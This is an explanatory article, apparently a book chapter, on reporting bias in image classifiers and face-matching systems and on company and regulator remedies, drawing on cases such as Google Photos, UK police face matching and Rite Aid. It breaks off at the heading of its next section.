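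Some findings about image classifiers resemble security flaws. If a tester discovers that adding a border to an explicit picture gets it past a content filter, publishing the trick will help people evade the filter. *To Err is AI* (2024), which describes a trial programme for reporting flaws in an open language model called OLMo, warns that disclosure informs users but also gives bad actors a guide to unpatched flaws. A finding that the same filter wrongly blocks women's holiday pictures is much less useful to bad actors. The case for delay therefore depends on whether publication would help someone do harm.

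A bias also can't be fixed with a single patch, as many security flaws can. A researcher can confirm that such a flaw is gone by trying the attack again. A company told about a bias might delete a label, raise a threshold or retrain the model, but any of these could leave high error rates for some group. The tester and the company may never agree that the problem is solved, so a tester who promises not to publish until then could be silent for years. Setting a publication date in advance, as *Gender Shades* did, avoids that delay.

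An error gap is harder for a company to confirm than a security flaw because the evidence is statistical. Engineers can often reproduce a reported break-in the same day, but they may measure a different error gap if they use other pictures or another threshold. *Gender Shades* did not share its test portraits with the companies it audited, which kept them from training on the portraits but also from rerunning the same test.

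X's security programme accepts a report only from the first person to find a vulnerability, and only if that person has not published it before X closes the report. A second report of the same vulnerability adds little, but a finding of bias becomes much more believable when a second tester finds the same error gap with other photographs. A rule that rewards only the first reporter would discourage the replication that evidence of bias needs.

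### Naming competitors together

Testers sometimes publish results for "Company A" and "Company B", so customers can't learn which product has the problem. Sometimes they test and name only one company, which informs customers but puts no pressure on its competitors. *Gender Shades* named three companies at once so that each would know the others had seen its results. If one improved its product, the others would look worse by comparison. A ranking of well-known companies also makes a better news story.

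The timing is consistent with this argument. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates one day apart, and all three companies released new versions within about six months. Amazon and Kairos, which the study had not named, still had large error gaps in August 2018. But nobody had tested their earlier versions, so they may have been improving too. A single study also cannot separate the effect of naming competitors from the effect of appearing in The New York Times.

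A tester who names the company may lose an account or face a legal threat, and the company can respond by closing public access to the classifier, as IBM and Kairos later did. These risks are good reasons to check the result carefully but weak reasons to withhold the name, because people who buy or use classifiers need to know which product has the fault in order to avoid it.

### The case for posting at once

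Companies can reply to public posts much sooner than the *Gender Shades* researchers saw a new product. Colin Madland posted his cropped picture on a Friday night. The thread became a major controversy over the weekend and had reached Twitter's staff by Monday, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Twitter published an explanation 13 days after the post. In the thermometer case, Google's service stopped returning "gun" within three days of AlgorithmWatch's overlay test.

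These replies did not repair the underlying models, however, and how quickly a company replies is a poor guide to how quickly it will make a repair. Google adjusted confidence scores, which is quicker than retraining a classifier. Twitter took about eight months to remove its cropping program, while IBM released its new version sooner than that.

Posting also works best for people who get attention. Portrait AI's users complained for 20 months without getting the fix they were promised. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, said in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* that companies often address only the loudest voices, while major problems persist for affected groups without contacts at a platform.

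It is usually reasonable to post an offensive label publicly at once. A screenshot provides most of the proof, publication doesn't help attackers, and the company can often disable the label within days. Someone who has just been given such a label has no obvious duty to wait for the company's convenience. A measured difference in error rates between groups is another matter, because the result could be wrong and the company can often spot a mistake in the method. Giving the company several weeks' private notice, with a fixed publication date, adds little delay compared with the months a test takes to prepare.

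Testers should finish collecting data before they tell anyone. A company that learns of a fault may change the model within days, and testers then can't collect more results from the old version.

### Finding the right inbox

A tester who decides to write to the company may have trouble finding out where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many researchers who look for flaws did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

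The survey included four company forms. Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's two accept only vulnerabilities, a term security professionals use for software threats. OpenAI's other form is for safety incidents. An error gap fits neither category well. The survey did not cover Amazon or Microsoft, which sell some of the most widely used image classifiers. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which could matter to a courier or student who depends on the product.

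If the fault appears in an app built on another firm's classifier, the tester should write to both companies, since either could have caused it. If several companies' products fail in the same way, the tester has to tell each company. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

### Twitter's bias bounty

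Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In 2021 Twitter held what it called the first bounty for algorithmic bias, using the cropping program it had begun to withdraw that May. Under the rules in Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), anyone with a HackerOne account could enter between July 30 and August 6. Twitter shared the model and its code, so entrants could run as many tests as they liked on their own computers. It asked for both measurements and written argument. Four judges with backgrounds in AI and information security graded the entries.

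Scoring was the hardest part of Twitter's bias bounty to design. Security bounties can draw on established measures of severity, but the team found little research that listed biases separately and gave each a value. According to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), the scores took account of the type of harm (such as stereotyping or psychological harm), how much damage it did and how many users it affected. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* explains that the company gave different types of harm different numbers of points to draw more attention to representational harms, which fairness research had often neglected.

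| Prize | Amount | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model favours slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chooses people with white hair in group pictures |
| Third | $500 | It favours English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It favours emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Padding around a picture prevents the crop |

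The winner, whom The Next Web (2021) names as Bogdan Kulynych, used a form of matched images. Kulynych's tool altered a face to raise the model's score for it, and the successful changes showed which features the model scored higher. Like any search for failures, this method shows the direction of a bias better than how often it affects real pictures.

The bounty received more than 30 entries in a week, some from people with no expertise in machine learning. Twitter's own study had compared race and gender, and entrants also looked at age, disability, religion, military service and language. Several entrants independently found similar harms. A security bounty would have treated these as duplicates, but here they made the findings more convincing.

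Kayser-Bril argued in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Twitter got this work very cheaply. A member of its ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". The prizes totaled $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and some 25 entrants got nothing. The average reward for a single security flaw was over $10,000. Kayser-Bril also noted that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant program to scrutiny, not the one that chooses which posts people see. Companies pay well for reports of security flaws because customers care about security and the law requires companies to disclose data breaches, but they have no comparable reason to pay for reports of bias.

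The effect on the product was small because Twitter had already begun removing the program. The company said it would use the scoring system in its internal risk assessments, but it didn't create a permanent channel for reporting bias. Twitter warned in the challenge rules that bias reports sent to its regular security bounty would be closed as "Not Applicable".

### Bounties since then

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League published a report on using bounties to find algorithmic harms. The report drew on interviews with people who run bounties or take part in them, and on a study of Twitter's challenge. The League found no clear best practice among the few companies that had tried such bounties. Rockstar Games, for example, had used one to find systematic errors in software that flags cheating players.

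The report's main concern was that a company could pay for a finding of bias and then keep it secret. A company that runs a bounty typically has the right to prevent publication of what participants find, as the Algorithmic Justice League explains, and the platforms that manage bounties depend on those companies for income. AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022) lists a guarantee of some public disclosure among the report's five main recommendations, along with fair pay and serious efforts to recruit participants from outside computer science. The report also warns that a bounty achieves little unless the company has people who can assess the findings and act on them.

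Few companies have followed Twitter. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) looked for existing programmes and found five. The non-profit Humane Intelligence planned a series of ten challenges, with support from Google.org, and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicts whether a prompt will draw a biased, inaccurate or misdirecting answer from a language model. A later challenge, which ran from October 6 to November 14, 2025, asked for ways to make video conferencing more accessible to neurodivergent people, according to Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services*. It was the last challenge the non-profit hosted itself, and for 2026 it planned to move the programme to Zindi, a data science competition platform.

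Bias bounties are contests with set topics and closing dates. They can train people to test AI systems, but someone who finds a bad label in a photo app today cannot use them to report it. The company's ordinary complaints form is more useful to that person.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI systems in numbered entries. *Incident 1305* concerns a UK police system with higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people. The system matches faces, which is a different task from labelling. The entry gives a date, a short description, the organisations that deployed the system and the groups it allegedly harmed. It links to four press reports, and software has classified the problem as unequal performance across groups. The entry doesn't name a developer, and its standard fields don't include error rates, thresholds or the model's version.

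The database accepts a new incident only if it has been reported elsewhere. But readers can add an unpublicised case, such as one documented only by a screenshot, as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, cause and harm are the same. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor that collects incidents automatically from news sources, so it misses any failure that never reached the news.

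Nobody can calculate a failure's frequency from such databases, for the same reason that nobody can calculate an error rate from user complaints. The databases are more useful as records of past failures. A team about to release an image labeller could read past entries and add the labels involved to its tests. Similarly, *To Err is AI* recounts that OLMo's developers changed the model's documentation to rule out use for legal advice after two recorded incidents involving it. The new documentation warns customers who read it, but the model itself works as before.

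### A standard report for several recipients

Reporting the same fault to several organisations currently means filling in several forms. The forms surveyed in *FLARE-AI* have between seven and 53 fields and classify harms in different ways. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report that all recipients could use. *FLARE-AI* implements this as a working online form and keeps the proposal's broad scope. It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Both an offensive label and an error gap would qualify.

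The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but a detailed report can fill up to 30. The reporter can download the report or choose which developers, security agencies and databases the system sends it to in a machine-readable format.

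The form's question about abuse material matters to people who test content filters. Possessing or sending such pictures can be a crime even for someone who wants to report them, so the form does not accept them and directs these reporters to the appropriate authorities.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and the developers clarified confusing terms and added "unknown" as an answer. The form can deliver a report to the right people but cannot make them act on it. *FLARE-AI* leaves the question of whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs to future research.

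### What to put in a report

Developers told the *FLARE-AI* team that a model's name is not enough for them to trace a fault, because one model may be sold in several versions and through several products. Organisations that receive reports also want to know whether the problem is already public, but only two of the 12 systems ask. A report on an image classifier should contain:

- The product, the model version, the country, and whether the tester used an API, an app or another firm's product.
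- The finding in one or two sentences, with the number of errors and the number of people in each group. For an offensive label, the exact image and output.
- The dates, the threshold and, for a general-purpose model, the wording of every question.
- How the tester chose the photographs and decided who belonged to which group, and how many labels or groups the tester compared in all.
- A sample of the failures, if the people in the pictures have agreed to this. It is better to keep the rest back, so that a later test can use pictures the company has not trained on.
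- Who could suffer from the error, and in which uses of the product.
- Other explanations that the test did not rule out, such as clothing or picture quality.
- Who else has the report, when the tester will publish it, and what the tester wants the company to do.

The invented thermometer test described earlier could be reported like this: "On March 2 and 3, we sent your labelling API 200 photographs of hands holding thermometers, each in a dark-skinned and a light-skinned version. At your default threshold, it returned 'gun' for 30 of the dark-skinned versions and 18 of the light-skinned ones. In 18 pairs only the dark-skinned version got the label, and in 6 only the light-skinned one did (p = 0.023). We chose this label before the test. A control edit to the background removed the label from two of the 30. We will publish on April 20 and will include your reply."

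An engineer could check every statement in that paragraph. If the company replies that it found no evidence of bias, the tester should ask how many photographs it used and how small a difference it could have detected. Google gave neither figure in the real thermometer case.

### Legal duties to report

Existing legal duties fall on the companies, not the outside tester. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A tester's dated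 report can therefore matter legally, because it helps show when the provider learned of the incident.

The Act also requires these providers to monitor how their systems perform after release. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan. It offered draft guidance and a draft form for incident reports in its *AI Act* consultation, which closed on November 7, 2025.

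It is less clear whether anyone has to comply yet with the duties to monitor and to report incidents, which formally took effect on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the EU AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the main requirements for them. Under the amended Act's *Article 113*, those sections apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on. Systems on the market before the relevant date also remain exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly.

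An offensive label in a photo app would almost certainly not trigger the duty, even after those dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields of stand-alone high-risk systems. These fields do not include ordinary photo labelling, but they may cover software that infers sensitive characteristics from faces and software that watches students during exams.

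Even for a high-risk system, an error gap measured in a test is not a serious incident unless the system has led to one of the harms in the Act's definition. These include death, serious damage to health and a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can be such a breach. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of recruitment software that systematically discriminates by ethnicity or gender across many applicants. On that reading, exam software that locked out many Black students could qualify, but a laboratory result showing that it might do so probably would not.

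A separate part of the Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This could cover a multimodal model used as a classifier, but only if the incident is serious.

The 2026 amendment also makes reports of bias easier for companies to investigate. It lets the makers and business users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. They may do this only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The amendment explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, so a company that receives a report about an ordinary image labeller may investigate it but does not have to.

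Where the duty to report applies, the provider must investigate the incident and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. No such rule covers an ordinary image labeller.

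## What companies and operators do after a finding

Within days of accepting a finding, a company can change the results its classifier shows, but retraining the model usually takes months. Companies therefore tend to make the quick change first, and some leave it in place for years.

### Blocking a label

Alciné posted his screenshot on Twitter on June 28, 2015, and Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied within hours. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*. An executive announced that the app would stop applying the label "gorilla" to groups of photos. The executive also promised that, over the longer term, Google would take more care with certain words in pictures of people and improve its recognition of dark-skinned faces.

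A block is a rule that runs after the model. The model still calculates a score for "gorilla", but the rule deletes the label before the app shows it or uses it in a search. An engineer can write this kind of rule quickly, and it stops even failures nobody has reported.

In January 2018, WIRED tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked, and the labelling service that Google sold to other businesses still recognised gorillas.

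By 2023 the block seemed to cover more animals. The New York Times searched a collection of 44 pictures, and Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app also missed most primates, and found "gorilla" only in pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals at all, while Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla". Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, did not name a gorilla but returned similar photographs of gorillas, so the software could probably recognise the animal.

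That test is three and a half years old. Google has since added a general-purpose model to its photo search, and a list of forbidden words may work less well on a model that can describe an ape without naming it.

Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to search for gorillas and the insult is serious. Google gave much the same reason in 2023. The difficulty of ruling out rare errors also supports removing the label. To show that a retrained model labels fewer than one in ten million photographs of Black people as gorillas, Google would need, by the rule of three, to test 30 million such photographs without an error. With billions of users, even that rate could produce some of these errors, while blocking the label prevents all of them.

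The block affects most users little, though one iPhone owner complained in 2019 that the phone couldn't find monkeys. A more serious objection is that while the label is off, nobody outside Google can tell whether the model still gives Black people high scores for "gorilla". Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the software failed again. Alciné was dismayed that the problem remained, and said he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

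A block list also covers only the words on it. It would not have stopped Apple's software from filing pictures of Black people under "Animal", and that label is hard to leave out of a photo library.

A narrower rule could hide "gorilla" only when the software also detects a person in the picture. Most zoo photographs would then keep their label. But the rule depends on a detector that may fail on the same people. Suppose the software wrongly applies the label to 500 photographs of Black people, and the detector misses 16.9% of the faces, as IBM's did with computer-generated Black faces in 2019. About 85 of the insulting labels would still appear. The number would be higher if failing to recognise a person makes the software more likely to mistake them for an ape.

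Blocking the labels completely was the right first response in 2015, but Google's silence about the models behind the block is harder to defend. The company could have published the scores its newer models gave photographs of people for the blocked labels. Outsiders could then have judged the fix without any user being shown the offensive labels.

### Raising a threshold

A company can also keep a label but require a higher confidence score before showing it. Google made this kind of change after the thermometer case. The higher threshold also removes some correct labels, and people who relied on them may object. The best-documented such objection came from UK police, whose system does face matching, a different task from labelling.

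Officers search the Police National Database with a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and the software returns similar faces from about 19 million custody photographs. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software, which the National Physical Laboratory reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this collection and 3,914 for people who were not. In the second set, any face returned above the threshold was a false positive.

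| Threshold | True match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

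At 0.80, the rate for Black people was about 140 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the rate for white people is so close to zero, but the gap of more than five percentage points is much too large to be due to chance.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of false positives and lowered the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true match rate now differed by race. The software found 97.9% of the Asian people in the collection, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

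A false positive can turn someone with an old custody photograph into a suspect. The laboratory estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group as often as they arrest it. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women accounted for 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong top candidates, while white men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. (The test collection held equal numbers from each group, so the shares in the real database will differ.)

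Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, used internal documents to trace how the police responded to bias in the technology. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

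Police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), so the higher threshold would have cut the number with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500. The most important figure is how many of the other 10,500 contained a true match, but neither the Home Office nor the council has given it. In the laboratory, even the 0.90 threshold lost fewer than one in ten true matches, but the volunteers' pictures were good, and true matches from blurred CCTV footage may score much lower. The police could have found out by counting how many past searches that led to a confirmed suspect would still have returned that match at the higher threshold. Without such a count, a fall in leads is a poor argument against the change, because the change was meant to remove false leads.

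The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office says the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach 99%, and the gaps between groups are large at all of those thresholds. Yet the Home Office describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

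Its main defence is that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. However, the laboratory did not test the human checks. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a face-matching vendor, says police inspectors later found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces did not always log their searches. Missing logs make it harder to know whether there were wrongful arrests.

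The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, learned of the bias in late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Biometrics* (2025), a minister said the department had briefed the regulator before publishing the results. The briefing took place a matter of days before publication.

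### Retraining or replacing the model

Retraining changes the classifier's scores. Developers collect more labelled pictures of the people it misclassifies, add them to the training set and train it again, often starting from the existing weights. They can also make the existing pictures of these people count for more. Training reduces the average error over all pictures, so a group with 10% of the pictures has only 10% of the influence on that average. Multiplying its errors by 5 and everyone else's by 5/9 gives the two groups equal influence. This requires no new photographs, but the model may memorise the few faces it has instead of learning how faces in that group vary.

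Collecting new photographs properly is expensive. Each image in Sony's consent-based test set cost about $74, and at that rate 50,000 training pictures would cost $3.7 million. Cheaper methods, such as IBM's use of Flickr photographs, have caused harm. In 2019, according to The New York Times, contractors gathering face scans to make a Google phone feature work better on dark skin targeted homeless people and students. Google executives called the incident "very disturbing".

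Retraining can greatly reduce an error gap, but only for customers who install the new version. UK police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's face-matching software, released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported the company's reply that several upgrades since then, up to version 5.9, had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. US government tests of other Cognitec models give this claim some support. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, the false match rate fell from 1.9% for a 2018 model to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024.

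In its reply, Cognitec puts much of the blame on its customer, the Home Office. This is partly fair, because the Home Office could have asked for a newer version. But a supplier is usually the first to know that its old model is biased, and it should warn everyone who still uses it.

The Home Office bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia. In laboratory tests it found every true match and returned no false positives for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The test images were much like those on which Cognitec's software had found nearly every true match, so the test may be too easy to show how well Idemia's algorithm will work on poor CCTV pictures.

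In December 2025 the Home Office expected to try the new algorithm in police work early in 2026. *Police* (2026), another Home Office written answer, dated March 25, 2026, put the trial in "the coming months" and mentioned £26 million for the national system that would use the algorithm. CaraComp reports that in November 2026 inspectors were still describing the police algorithm as biased. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the council counted in the same way, that share is larger than the 56% the council recorded before it briefly raised the threshold.

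A replacement was therefore on its way for most of the time that the police kept using the biased version at the lower, more permissive threshold. They could have kept the higher threshold until the replacement arrived, or used the lower one only for the most serious crimes.

### Removing a feature

In February 2020, Google told customers of its image-labelling service that it would replace the labels "man" and "woman" with "person", because someone's appearance does not reveal their gender. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face service would stop guessing emotion and gender. It closed these features to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to adapt. Microsoft's reasons included the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and doubts about whether such guesses are reliable across regions and groups of people.

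Removing a biased output is easy, since the company can map two labels to one word or delete a field from the response. It also ends all errors in that output. Removal is the natural remedy when no photograph could justify the label, as Katzman and colleagues argue about gender and Lewicki and colleagues argue about beauty scores.

Removing the label "woman" from an image classifier does not change the associations in its remaining labels. A service that applies labels such as "hairstyle" to images of women far more often than to images of men will still do so.

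Some people also lose something useful when a company removes a feature. A blind person may want to know that a photo from a friend shows a smiling woman, and Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind users. Customers without an exception can use Amazon's service, which still guesses gender, or ask a general-purpose model to guess gender or mood. Removing a field from an API doesn't stop such a model from guessing, so the company also has to train it to refuse.

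An operator can suspend a feature instead of removing it. Essex Police stopped using live face matching, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches* reports that the force has since resumed use and planned nine deployments between July 31 and August 9. A pause protects people while the operator runs tests, and it makes most sense where officers can provide any immediate public benefit of the system in another way.

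### Leaving a market

On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Within days, Amazon banned police use of its face matching for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a federal law governed it. Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely.

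When a company leaves the market, it stops selling the faulty product, and a well-known company's departure can make lawmakers pay attention. But customers may keep running the software they already have, and the remaining suppliers may be less accurate or less open to outside tests. Facial recognition was a small business for IBM, so leaving cost it little.

In 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office for a platform to match fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers. IBM said the contract did not conflict with its 2020 letter, because it still sold no general-purpose facial recognition and the platform could not pick faces out of video of a crowd. The contract may be consistent with the letter's exact words, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was abandoning facial recognition would not have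 expected it.

### Orders from regulators

Companies chose the remedies described so far and could undo them, but a regulator can impose one. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against unfair business practices, reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used face-matching software in hundreds of shops to compare customers with pictures of suspected shoplifters.

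The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition software had produced thousands of false matches, more often in shops in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not checked the software's accuracy before using it, and had put many poor-quality pictures on its watchlist. For one person on that list, the software raised more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. Anyone reading the log could have seen, without a test set, that most of those alerts were wrong.

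The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security in its shops for five years. The company had to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and tell the firms it had shared them with to do the same. If it later introduced another system that identified customers by their bodies or faces, it would have to test for bias, notify the people on its list, investigate complaints and switch the system off if it could not control the risks.

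These terms are stronger than any that a company in this account has accepted voluntarily, but they came three years after Rite Aid stopped using the software and did not include payments to the people the company had accused. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. The order did not bind other retailers, and Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with about three years of the ban left.

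The FTC can also act against a maker that denies bias without evidence. In December 2024 it announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this, and that it had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people while claiming to have used millions of faces. IntelliVision may no longer make such claims without reliable tests. A regulator could act in the same way against the maker of an image labeller, since advertising law does not depend on the kind of classifier.

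The UK government announced plans in November 2026 for a law on the use of facial recognition by police and other public bodies, with a new independent body that could enforce standards. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) gives only an outline of these plans. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked whether the new body would have enough resources and how anyone would enforce the rules on private companies.

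### Disputing the finding

A company may reply that there is nothing to fix, and sometimes it is right. VU Amsterdam convinced the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Robin Pocornie's login problems had causes other than her skin colour. Amazon reasonably objected that the ACLU had tested face matching at a threshold meant for less serious uses.

Amazon gave a much weaker answer to a later audit, a follow-up to *Gender Shades* that found a large error gap in the company's gender classifier. In January 2019, Matt Wood of AWS replied that Amazon had run its latest software on similar parliamentary portraits and a million other faces, and had found no false matches at the 99% threshold. But Amazon had tested face matching, while the audit had tested gender classification, and Wood himself stressed that the two use different technology.

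Google said it had found no sign of the alleged bias in the thermometer case, and Microsoft said the same after The Guardian tested its content filter, but neither company gave counts. AWS requires customers who publish a benchmark to include everything needed to repeat it, and companies should meet the same standard when they rebut a finding. A rebuttal is worth taking seriously if the company tested the same task and reported the version, the threshold and the number of people in each group.

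Operators of face-matching systems often blame their staff. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how employees of a Sainsbury's supermarket in London told a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave and took his shopping. Sainsbury's and its supplier, Facewatch, said that the software had correctly raised an alert about somebody else and that the staff had approached the wrong man. If so, the shop needs a better procedure, and retraining the model would not help. But employees who are sent to confront a stranger based on a picture on a phone are part of the system, so its error rate should include their mistakes.

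### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Quick step | Longer repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare insulting label | Block the label in every product that uses the model | Retrain, then check which photographs of people score highest for the label | Related labels such as "animal", and lost searches for the real thing |
| An insulting answer from a general-purpose model | Filter the words and instruct the model to avoid them | Further training, with repeated tests in several wordings | The same insult in other words |
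| More false positives for one group | Raise the threshold for everyone | Retrain or replace the model | More missed cases, perhaps unequally spread |
| One group often given the wrong one of two labels | Warn customers and withhold uncertain answers | Retrain on more varied pictures, or remove the labels | More people without an answer |
| A label that no picture can justify | Remove it | None needed | The same guess from another product |
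| True labels chosen by stereotype | Drop the least useful labels | Change which details the training labels mention, then retrain | Associations nobody has compared |
| An old, biased version still in use | Warn customers and raise the threshold | Update or replace it | Decisions already made |
| Staff who trust weak matches | Suspend use | Training, records and a second check | People already accused |

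A temporary fix works best alongside a longer-term repair. Blocking a label or raising its confidence threshold limits the harm while engineers retrain the model, and a company that announces a date for reviewing the temporary fix is less likely to leave it in place for years.

### What people already harmed are owed

Fixing a classifier often changes only its future outputs. A photo app may store its labels when a user adds a picture, so the company also has to run the new model on existing libraries. An operator that has used a classifier to judge people can rerun old cases on the corrected system and contact everyone whose result changes.

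UK police ran more than half a million facial recognition searches between 2018 and 2024, but it is unknown how many people they questioned after a false match, as Wilding and Boffey point out. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine whether there were wrongful arrests, but inspectors can't trace searches that nobody recorded. Elected police commissioners complained that those in charge knew of the failures and didn't tell the affected communities, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance*.

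The operator should first tell a person who lost work, entry or freedom which system was involved, what it returned and who acted on it. It should also reverse the decision, tell the person it has done so, and correct the record with anyone else who received the accusation. Uber restored Pa Edrissa Manjang's access without telling him. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face to find out that he was not on its list. This left him to clear his own name and gave more of his data to the company that held the list.

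Compensation should reflect the loss. Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher. The discount chain B&M wrongly accused another man, Byron Long, of stealing goods worth £75 and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. A voucher might be adequate for a delayed purchase, but not for a public accusation of theft, let alone months without pay.

The harm from an insulting label in a private photo library is harder to value in money, and few people would sue over it. The company can still apologise to the person directly, explain the cause once it has found it, and later report whether the underlying model has improved.

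Orders such as the one against Rite Aid rightly require companies to delete photographs they should never have collected, but those photographs and the match records may be the only proof that someone was wrongly accused. An operator should notify the people affected and offer them copies of their records before deleting anything.

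## Checking whether a fix worked

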